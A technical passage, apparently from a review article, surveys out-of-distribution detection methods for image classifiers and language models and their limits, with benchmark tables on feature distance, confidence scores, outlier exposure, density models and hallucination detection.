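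In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of the variation in a layer's input a decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output, which avoided the difficulty of estimating mutual information. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, this share fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, excluding layers that process one position at a time. Much of this loss comes from the architecture. How much a layer has to compress its input predicted the loss more consistently than depth did, and the difference between trained and random weights varied from network to network.

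SimCLR's training may also discard useful information. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) argues that contrastive methods keep roughly what the two altered copies of an image share, and can lose useful information that only one copy contains. For example, if one crop shows a person's mouth and the other shows only their hair, a smile doesn't help to match the two crops, so the model may discard it.

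Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) tested the faces example directly in *Challenging the Classical View*. They trained networks to recognise 1,503 people and then froze the weights. Using features from several depths, they trained only a final layer to name seven expressions in a separate collection of photographs. Naming expressions became easier with depth, whereas it should have become harder if the networks had been discarding expression.

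That result is evidence against strict label blindness, but it doesn't show that the detector works. Schwartz and colleagues also found that the features for identity and the features for expression pointed in increasingly separate directions. A layer trained on expression labels can learn which directions encode expression, but a distance score uses no labels and adds up all the directions. Differences between people may therefore outweigh a difference in expression, much as irrelevant dimensions weaken Mahalanobis distance. The detector could then miss a change in expression even though the features encode it.

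### Holding out a quarter of the classes

To find out how unlabelled detectors do in practice, Yang, Yu and Desell devised the Adjacent OOD test. They train on a random 75% of the classes in a dataset and use the other 25% as OOD. They do this three times with different random splits. Because all the images come from the same source, a detector can't succeed by recognising an unfamiliar style. ImageNet-OOD has a similar purpose, but it leaves out new classes that people confuse with known ones, while the Adjacent OOD test keeps them.

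The tests used photographs of faces with seven expressions, 196 kinds of car (sorted by make, model and year), and 101 dishes. The table gives the average AUROC. The rotation network learns to tell which way up an image is. The diffusion method masks parts of an image, fills them in and compares the result with the original. CLIPN extends CLIP, which matches images with captions. CLIPN receives the names of the known classes but doesn't train on these datasets.

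| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network, MSP | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Diffusion | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, best variant on cars and food | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

On faces and cars, the methods that learn without labels or captions do little better than guessing. Labels help a great deal, but not enough to produce a reliable detector. The supervised network's FPR95 was 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food, so it accepted more than four in five images from classes it had never seen. It can't name those classes, so it also misclassified every one of the images it accepted from them. The researchers trained the networks on 64-by-64-pixel images, which probably made the small differences between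 car models harder to learn with or without labels.

In this comparison, the supervised network uses MSP and SimCLR uses distances, so the gap could come from the type of score rather than the labels. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports both types of score for the same supervised ResNet-50, with a third of the classes held out in each of ten collections, including satellite photographs, tissue slides and playing cards. The average AUROC was 78.3 for MSP, 78.4 for Mahalanobis distance and 76.1 for nearest-neighbour distance, so the type of score hardly mattered.

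Training on labels did affect detection. Fine-tuning DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, on the labelled classes raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 65.1 to 75.8 on the held-out classes, but lowered it from 99.6 to 91.0 on images from unrelated collections. Fine-tuning RoBERTa had the same two effects on text.

Some scores respond weakly to new meaning even when the network has learned from labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grouped classes from ImageNet-21K by how much they differed from the known classes in meaning and in appearance. The AUROC of two scores, GradNorm and RankFeat, hardly changed as the difference in meaning grew.

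### Where detection without labels works

SimCLR does much better on CIFAR. In the Adjacent OOD test, its nearest-neighbour AUROC was 77.6 on CIFAR-10 and 68.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.3 and 78.3 for supervised MSP. The CIFAR-10 results varied by six to eight points between runs, so the gap there is uncertain. Yang, Yu and Desell suggest that the classes in these datasets look more different from one another. An airplane doesn't look like a dog, so features that distinguish one photograph from another also tend to separate the classes.

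SimCLR detects OOD images almost perfectly when they come from an unrelated collection. With faces, cars or food as ID and CIFAR images as OOD, its AUROC was between 98.1 and 99.8. But the same kind of detector was barely better than chance at detecting new facial expressions and new cars, a failure that testing only on unrelated images would not have revealed.

*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) uses cat breeds to illustrate how labels can help detection. A network trained on Ragdoll and Sphynx cats without breed labels gives a third breed, the Scottish Fold, features indistinguishable from those of the first two. Training with the labels makes the Scottish Fold easier to separate.

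CLIPN is the more interesting exception because it beat the supervised network on cars and food without training on either collection. Yang, Yu and Desell looked at captioned photographs from its earlier training and found that captions naming a car model or a dish went with pictures much like the test images. Captions containing "angry" often went with pictures of something other than a face, such as a fist. This fits the results on faces, where CLIPN's three variants scored between 44.2 and 58.7, although a handful of example pictures is weak evidence.

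CLIPN doesn't contradict the theorem, because Yang, Yu and Desell exclude this kind of caption pretraining from their proof. A caption that names the car in a picture gives the same information as a label. CLIPN had probably also seen captions for many of the held-out cars and dishes that the test treated as new. A car model released after the captions were collected would be a harder test.

This matters to a user only if new classes will resemble the known ones. Yang, Yu and Desell prove that a random sample might miss a class. Their theorem says that no finite training set can rule out an unseen class, which is too strong, because someone who tosses a coin until both sides have come up has seen every class. Their practical argument is better. A collection of diseases assembled today can't include the diseases of the future, and some of those will look like present ones. They consider a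 collection of Second World War aircraft much safer, because no new types will be added to that category.

### Small edits to text

The held-out cars and expressions belong to classes the network can't name. A label-altering change can also turn one known class into another, and *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* has some of the clearest tests of this. Besides their 14 pairs of text collections, Arora and colleagues ran MSP and perplexity on eight "challenge sets", which other researchers had built to expose the weaknesses of classifiers. In one set, people rewrote IMDB film reviews with as few edits as possible so that positive reviews became negative and negative ones positive. The others contain sentence pairs, with Multi-NLI as the ID collection. Six of the eight are:

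| Challenge set | How it differs from the ID texts | MSP AUROC | Perplexity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited reviews | Minimal edits reverse the opinion | 63.7 | 53.5 |
| Antonyms | The sentences match except for a word of opposite meaning | 55.3 | 4.5 |
| Numerical reasoning | The answer depends on quantities | 75.8 | 27.5 |
| HANS | The sentences share most of their words, but the second doesn't follow | 55.0 | 98.3 |
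| Negation | The second sentence ends with "and false is not true" | 60.5 | 44.5 |
| Length mismatch | The first sentence ends with "and true is true", five times over | 51.6 | 19.6 |

Perplexity is poor at detecting the edited reviews because it averages over the whole text. Suppose a review has 230 tokens and a perplexity of 50, and an edit replaces five of them with words that are ten times less probable. The perplexity rises to about 52.6, but ordinary reviews differ from one another by far more. Even a word-count classifier trained on labelled examples of original and edited reviews had an AUROC of only 77.5, although the same approach reached at least 97 on all seven other sets.

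MSP fails on HANS because of a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In Multi-NLI, when two sentences share most of their words, the second often follows from the first. A classifier can learn that shortcut and apply it to a pair such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". It then gives the wrong answer with a high MSP.

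Perplexity flags almost all HANS examples, probably because the sentences, generated from templates, have stiff, uniform phrasing, rather than because the labels are surprising. A pair from the same templates in which the second sentence *did* follow from the first would presumably look just as unusual.

On antonyms, perplexity is far worse than guessing. An AUROC of 4.5 means that the antonym pair had lower perplexity than an ordinary pair about 95% of the time. This happens because repetition makes text easy to predict. If two sentences have ten tokens each, and every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity of the pair is 50. If the second sentence instead copies the first except for one word, the nine copied tokens might each have a probability of 1/2, and the changed one 1/1,000. The perplexity of the pair then falls to about 14, even though the word that reverses the meaning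 is very improbable.

Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because perplexity would then have an AUROC of 95.5 on antonyms but 1.7 on HANS, and nobody knows in advance which kind of text will arrive. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could also add repetition to get past this type of detector.

Some of these missed changes cause no classification error. If someone changes "a dreadful film" to "a delightful film" and the classifier changes its answer from negative to positive, the classifier is right and its confidence should be high. The edited review is an ordinary positive review, so new-class detection should not flag it. Failure detection should flag only the edited reviews that the classifier gets wrong.

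This limits what we can conclude from a low AUROC. Suppose the classifier is right about every original review and 90% of the edited ones. A perfect failure detector would rank the 10% that the classifier gets wrong above everything else, but it wouldn't need to separate the rest from the originals. If it didn't separate them, its AUROC for distinguishing edited reviews from originals would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, lower than the 0.637 that MSP achieved. Arora and colleagues report how well each score detected the challenge sets but not the classifier's accuracy on them, so their results don't show how many of the missed reviews the classifier got wrong.

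## Do combined scores, ensembles, larger models or training on outliers remove the failures?

Li and colleagues argue that no small repair will fix these failures, because feature distance and confidence measure the wrong thing. For a user who wants to know whether an input came from a different distribution, the relevant quantity is the odds

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

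Training a classifier on ID data provides no information about p(x | OOD), so a detector built from that classifier must rely on an assumption about where OOD inputs lie. MSP works if they lie near class boundaries, and feature distance works if they lie far from the training features. Most proposed fixes either combine these assumptions or add examples of OOD inputs.

### Combining features with logits

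The last layer of a classifier discards information. If a change to the features is at right angles to every class's weight vector, all the logits stay the same, so no uncertainty score can respond to it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, restore some of this information by adding an imaginary class:

1. Find the main directions of the training features (512 or 1,000 of them, depending on the network).
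2. Measure r, the length of the residual, which is the part of the input's features outside these directions.
3. Multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that αr equals the largest logit on average over the training examples.
4. Treat αr as the logit of the imaginary class and apply softmax to all the logits. The imaginary class's probability is the OOD score.

The probability of the imaginary class ranks inputs in the same order as αr minus the energy score. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 have an energy score of 4.07. The imaginary class then gets a probability of 48% if αr is 4 and 98% if αr is 8. The original MSP is 94% in both cases.

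The table gives AUROCs for BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-O contains photographs that its creators selected to fool detectors.

| Score | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 63.6 |
| Residual length | 97.7 | 80.6 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| ViM | 98.9 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 83.9 |

ViM beat both of the scores it combines on all four collections, but two other scores did better on iNaturalist, where the best reached 93.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that ViM trailed there because iNaturalist photographs have the shortest residuals, averaging 4.65 compared with 8.16 for textures. On a vision transformer, ViM's average lead over Mahalanobis distance was only 0.2 points.

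Li and colleagues tried an even simpler combination, adding the normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores. On textures, the sum did better than either score alone for some networks. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage, and ViM didn't consistently beat the single scores either.

No combination of scores can recover a difference that the features don't contain. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so adding them to a feature score adds no new information about the input. ViM can recover information that the last layer discards, but not information lost in earlier layers.

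### Keeping right answers above wrong ones

Combining scores can also make failure detection worse. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar photographs. The AUROC was 90.4 for MSP and 80.6 for ViM, which adds a residual to another score. The residual alone had an AUROC of 47.6, close to chance, so adding it reorders familiar photographs more or less at random.

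Their alternative, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), multiplies instead of adding. With MSP as the main score, it is

C = −(1 − MSP) × [1 + exp(−(s − a)/σ)]

The system should reject a prediction when C is low. The feature score s, such as the negative of the residual length, tends to be lower for OOD inputs. σ is the standard deviation of s on ID data, and a is the mean of s on ID data minus 3σ.

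| MSP | Feature score s | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | at the ID mean | −0.105 |
| 0.90 | 1 standard deviation below | −0.114 |
| 0.90 | 5 standard deviations below | −0.84 |
| 0.20 | at the ID mean | −0.84 |

Ordinary variation in the feature score hardly changes SIRC's combined score, C, so MSP still determines the ranking of familiar photographs. When the feature score is extremely low, a prediction with 90% confidence ranks the same as one with 20% confidence and an ordinary feature score. But if MSP is exactly 1, C is zero whatever the features are, so SIRC can't reject a completely confident prediction.

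With the residual as its feature score, SIRC matched MSP's AUROC of 90.4 for finding wrong answers, so it avoids the damage that adding scores does to failure detection. It also raised the average AUROC for separating OOD images from correctly classified photographs from 91.0 to 92.6 over nine collections. Most of this gain came from random noise (89.3 to 98.2) and textures (92.9 to 96.0). SIRC didn't help with the hardest new classes, those most similar to the known ones, where it scored 85.5 and MSP scored 85.6.

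Xia and Bouganis also point out that a system meant to reject all wrong predictions does not need to distinguish misclassified familiar inputs from new ones. This weakens, for failure detection, Li and colleagues' objection that uncertainty scores do not separate ambiguous photographs from new classes.

### Ensembles and epistemic uncertainty

Someone collecting examples of new classes does need to separate ambiguity from novelty. One approach considers many plausible settings of the network's weights, Θ, and splits the entropy of their average prediction into two parts:

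H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + I(y; Θ)

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which is the mutual information between the label and the weights, and it is high when different settings give different answers. An ensemble approximates this by training several networks. Here are two cases for an ensemble of two networks and two classes, measured in nats:

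| First network | Second network | Predictive entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so MSP can't distinguish them, but the epistemic part of the uncertainty can. The epistemic part still misses an OOD input if both networks confidently choose the same class.

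A more basic objection, from Li and colleagues, is that epistemic uncertainty measures uncertainty about the model's weights. This shrinks as ID data accumulate, but OOD inputs remain just as possible. Suppose a two-class model receives an OOD input, and the gap between its logits has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 across the plausible weights. The average probability of the leading class is then about 0.84. With 100 times as much training data, none of it resembling this input, the standard deviation falls to about 1. If the mean stays at 10, the probability rises to 0.9999.

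In one test, researchers fitted a Bayesian last layer to the features of a ResNet-18, with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single fixed classifier.

The argument is strongest for a last layer trained on fixed features, because enough data determine its weights and therefore its predictions on every input. A whole deep network is more flexible, so many settings of its weights may fit all the ID data and still disagree on other inputs. Detectron tests for this kind of disagreement, and more ID data won't necessarily remove it.

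### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure gives the network examples from outside the known classes during training and teaches it to be uncertain about them. The training loss is

L = (cross-entropy on ID examples) + λ × (cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the predictions on outliers)

With three classes, predicted probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 for an outlier give a second term of 2.40. The term is smallest, at log 3 (about 1.10), when all three probabilities are equal.

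Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure (λ = 0.5), which adds a separate collection of outlier photographs to training. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six OOD collections, but not on handwritten digits, which look very unlike the outlier photographs. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10 points on covariate-shifted images of the same classes, which included photographs from other collections and images with blur, noise or fog. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of unusual images may also make its predictions uncertain on unusual images of the classes it was trained to recognize.

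Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found the same conflict in a range of methods that train on outliers. Some lost about 15 points of accuracy when the test images contained even slight noise. They also proved a lower limit on the classification loss for shifted images of known classes:

loss on shifted images ≥ C − √2 × √(excess loss on new classes) − 2d

The excess loss is how far the outlier term, measured on new classes, is above its minimum. C is a constant, and d measures how differently classifiers of the chosen type can behave on new classes and on shifted images. As the network becomes less certain about new classes, the excess loss falls and the lower limit rises.

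The limit is uninformative if d is large, and it applies to cross-entropy rather than accuracy. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each has a high loss but still classifies the input correctly. The theorem therefore explains why confidence falls on shifted images, but the evidence that accuracy falls comes from the experiments.

The accuracy loss may also be avoidable. Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose training one kind of uncertainty for new classes and keeping it separate from the kind that affects noisy images of known classes. In their comparison, this was the only method trained on outliers that classified shifted images at least as accurately as the ordinary network.

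*Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review, reports that training on outliers (outlier exposure) often makes misclassified examples of known classes harder to detect.

### An extra class for everything else

Developers can add a class called "other" and train the network to assign outliers to it, instead of spreading their probability over the known classes. This addresses Li and colleagues' main objection. An ideally trained network would give "other" a probability that reflects how common an input is among the outliers compared with the ID data. This is the ratio in the odds at the start of this section, with the training outliers in place of the real OOD inputs. But training outliers can differ arbitrarily from real OOD inputs, as *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes.

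Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "other" class, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. A collection broader than these two outlier classes would cover more cases, but a developer can't collect examples of an object that nobody has anticipated, such as unusual debris in front of a self-driving car.

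### Larger networks

Larger networks with more varied training data detect new classes better. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP had an FPR95 of 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

Li and colleagues applied their linear oracle to twelve networks to estimate how much error remains in the features themselves. Even with ViT-G/14, the oracle's error (one minus its AUROC) was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. This means that a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups still ranks more than one in 20 pairs of familiar and new-class photographs in the wrong order. The best of six practical scores was consistently worse than the oracle, and using OOD data to choose the feature directions again closed much of the gap.

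Scale may help partly because larger pretraining datasets include some of the supposedly new classes. In a comparison of 54 networks, MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on the known classes hardly differed from that of similar networks. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on its classes.

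*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap between supervised classifiers and detectors fitted only to ID data. The study switched off parts of image, text and document transformers and recorded how their features changed. In 19 tests, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. For house numbers, the best detector fitted only to ID data came within 0.001 of the linear classifier's AUROC. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, a topic held out of training, the best such detector reached only 0.595, compared with 0.882 for the linear classifier.

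If OOD inputs differ from ID inputs by a fixed shift, and both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends only on the length of the shift in standard deviations, not on its direction. The detector therefore cannot give extra weight to the direction in which the two groups differ.

The same study shows that a poor result can also come from a faulty test. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, a supposedly new class of document. But the memos had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

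### Models of the training data

A density model estimates p(x) for ID data directly, without a classifier. A more accurate density model does not necessarily detect OOD inputs better, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional counterexample. The ID values, the OOD values and the density model all have Gaussian distributions with variance 1. The ID values have mean 0 and the OOD values have mean 2. A value is suspicious if the model gives it a low density. The table shows the AUROC for three choices of the model's mean, both for these OOD values and for OOD values centred on −2.

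| Mean of the density model | AUROC, OOD centred on 2 | AUROC, OOD centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The exact model flags unusually high and unusually low values equally. Moving its mean to the left makes it flag high values more and low values less, which improves detection when all the OOD values are high. Detection is best as the mean approaches minus infinity, where the fit is worst. This only works if developers already know on which side the OOD values lie. The example proves that a model with a better fit can be worse at detection, but it gives developers no reason to prefer a bad model.

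The same thing happens with real images. Li and colleagues trained density models of several sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. As the fit to the faces improved, AUROC first rose and then fell. They also tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, on ImageNet. It detected iNaturalist photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately even though it had never trained on them.

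Density also depends on details that may not matter to the user. Suppose half of the training photographs show dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, spread evenly over ten. Each cat breed is then 100 times as common as each dog breed, so a perfect model of the breeds would assign every dog a probability 100 times lower than every cat's. A user looking for new species would consider both familiar.

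Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the principled score is a likelihood ratio rather than a density. This fits the odds formula, but someone still has to choose a model of OOD inputs, and the misspelled spam in the Llama 2 experiments shows how that choice can go wrong.

### When an imperfect score is enough

A detector can be useful without recognising every possible OOD input. A hospital that expects rulers in some of its skin images can choose a score and a layer that respond to rulers, and check them on a few examples. *COOD* (2024) describes a combination of scores with learned weights. The combination beat the best single score on near, intermediate and far OOD images, but it needs outside data for training. Li and colleagues accept that an "other" class can work when its examples represent later inputs, and that pretraining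 on many classes generally helps.

There is also theoretical work on when detection is possible without any OOD examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call detection learnable if a method can get as close as we like to the lowest possible error, given enough ID examples. It is uniformly learnable if we can also say in advance how many examples are enough, whatever the ID distribution turns out to be. All their results in this table assume that ID and OOD inputs never overlap:

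| Further assumption | Learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates ID from OOD inputs | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| The ID or OOD density changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| The ID region is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The ID region is convex and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No |

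Even if the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, reliable detection isn't guaranteed, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions. A detector that accepts only inputs that are certain to be ID must therefore reject too many new ID inputs.

This problem is solved if every OOD input is known to be more than a distance τ from every possible ID input. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example without ever accepting an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. For example, with training values of 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0 and a τ of 0.5, it accepts values from 0.5 to 1.9 and from 2.5 to 3.5.

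This is nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, so the theorem gives a condition under which a feature-distance score is guaranteed to work with enough data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties like this. For a classifier, however, the gap has to exist in the features, even if the images look very different. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

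## Do the same failures appear in language models?

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, its last layer turns the features, usually called the hidden state in language models, into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Each step is therefore a classification, so we can compute all the earlier scores for it.

A whole answer is harder to score because many different sentences can be correct, and a long answer may contain only one wrong word. What counts as OOD is also less clear. Someone who fine-tunes a model on BBC news can treat BBC news as ID, but a general-purpose model is trained on such a wide range of text that few prompts are clearly outside it. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that developers often keep this training text secret, and that computing even the average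 feature vector over all of it would take too much computation.

### Uncertainty about wording and about content

Token entropy is the predictive entropy at a single step, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model starts its answer with "Canberra" or "It", each with probability 0.5. The token entropy is 0.69 nats, even if both answers name the same city.

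Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the content of an answer rather than its wording. In its simplest form, we sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups' shares. If four of five answers say Canberra in different words and one says Sydney, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats. Treating the five answers as five different strings would give 1.61 nats. This method takes extra computation because, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, semantic entropy always requires several answers.

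Hidden-state distance is the language-model version of a feature-distance score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the Mahalanobis distance from a text's hidden state to the mean of the training texts' hidden states. The texts have no class labels, so one mean replaces the class means. We can measure the distance for the prompt, the answer or both.

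### Unfamiliar requests and foreign domains

Early work used transformers as classifiers. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise 150 types of request to a digital assistant, then tested it on requests of other types. Mahalanobis distance detected these better than MSP, with an AUROC of 98.4 compared with 97.1, and an FPR95 of 7.3% compared with 12.5%. In feature space, the known requests varied mainly along about as many directions as there were classes, and the unfamiliar ones stood out in the remaining directions.

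The distance score still failed on new requests that resembled known ones. For instance, the detector accepted a request to read out a friend's text message because the assistant could handle requests to send one.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, showed how much the result depends on the type of change. They measured Mahalanobis distance in RoBERTa's features before and after fine-tuning on the ID task. The table gives the FPR95 for four of their nine pairs:

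| ID texts | OOD texts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews | 0% | 8.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0% | 28.5% |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News, some categories | News, other categories | 93.9% | 46.7% |

Without fine-tuning, the features form one tight cluster per source. The average angle between the means of the known news categories was only about 3 degrees, and fine-tuning for one pass through the data raised it to 89 degrees. The model without fine-tuning therefore separates sources almost perfectly but barely distinguishes new news categories from known ones (AUROC 0.550). This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on RoBERTa.

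### Translation and summarisation

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, moved from classifiers to models that write. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC articles and trained a separate transformer to translate English into French. Their method works as follows:

1. Average the hidden states over the input's tokens to get an input embedding, and over the output's tokens to get an output embedding.
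2. Fit one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training inputs and another to those of the training outputs.
3. Fit a background Gaussian for each, using a broad collection of web text.
4. Subtract the Mahalanobis distance to the background from the distance to the training data.

They compared these relative distances with the perplexity of the model's own output. Perplexity here has a different role from the one it had in Arora and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-2 measured how surprising the input was. A summariser's output perplexity shows how confidently it chose its words, so it is closer to MSP. The AUROCs for detecting that an article or conversation didn't come from the BBC were:

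| Source of the text | Output perplexity | Input distance | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Other news publishers | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Forum conversations | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Chat conversations | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The model was generally more confident about CNN and Daily Mail articles than about BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the fluent but useless summary "All images are copyrighted".

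In translation, perplexity had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine test sets. Input distance scored at least 0.80 on eight of them but only 0.39 on legal texts, which shared the most vocabulary with the training data. Failing to detect the legal texts did little harm because the model translated them well.

Finding unfamiliar inputs is a different task from predicting which outputs are bad. For the second task, Ren, Luo and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Human raters scored the summaries from 1 to 5, and the table shows how well each score predicted their ratings:

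| Score | BBC articles only | BBC and three other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Input distance | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output distance combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance barely predicted summary quality within BBC articles. It did well on the mixed set, probably because it separated sources the model summarised well from those it summarised badly. Perplexity, by contrast, did poorly on chat conversations alone, where its τ fell to 0.068.

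Ren, Luo and colleagues therefore combined perplexity and distance by converting each score to a percentile rank and adding the two ranks. In translation, where an automatic measure replaced the human raters, τ on the mixed set was 0.286 for perplexity, 0.195 for input distance and 0.361 for the two combined.

### Wrong answers to familiar questions

These experiments had a known training set and a visible change of source. Users of general-purpose models mostly worry about hallucinations. Some researchers use this word for any false statement, and others for a statement that the supplied document or the training data doesn't support. Under either definition, a model can hallucinate on an ordinary prompt, such as a plain question about a well-known country, and it can correctly answer an unusual one, such as a question in an odd dialect.

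Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found many errors of the second kind. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each trivia question six times, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. When they asked these questions again with different surrounding text, 4% to 14% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model, the wording and the set of questions. For example, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt included an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

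Some of these wrong answers had high certainty. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), also reports wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy on questions the model could answer correctly.

Training on a vast number of similar sentences lets a model write a fluent sentence about Greenland even when it names the wrong animal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing also reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average.

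Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats, because it only picks up guesses that change from one sample to the next. If all five sampled answers are Sydney, they form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes this failure as common. Token entropy is also low if the model always gives the same wrong city in the same words. The distance score may also miss the error, because the question is an ordinary one and its hidden state needn't be far from those of other questions.

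Another reason low entropy doesn't identify correct answers is that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions also produces "I don't know" with low entropy, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out. Entropy then can't distinguish honest refusals from confidently stated facts or inventions.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The four tasks were short factual questions, long factual answers, questions about things that don't exist, and answers based on a supplied document. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because the same model produces both the right and the wrong answers, so the wrong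 ones need not look unusual.

No score was reliable everywhere. For the same model, the rankings of the scores agreed only weakly between tasks, with an average τ of 0.09 to 0.13. On answers based on a document, the number of tokens was the best signal for the larger Llama, with an AUROC of 0.75. The share of its answers containing a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, since a longer answer has more places where an error can occur.

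### Adapting OOD scores to errors

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues had more success with two scores from image classification. One is fDBD, Liu and Qin's score based on distances to class boundaries. The other, NCI, measures how closely the features line up with the weight vector of the leading class. With tokens as the classes, three things had to change:

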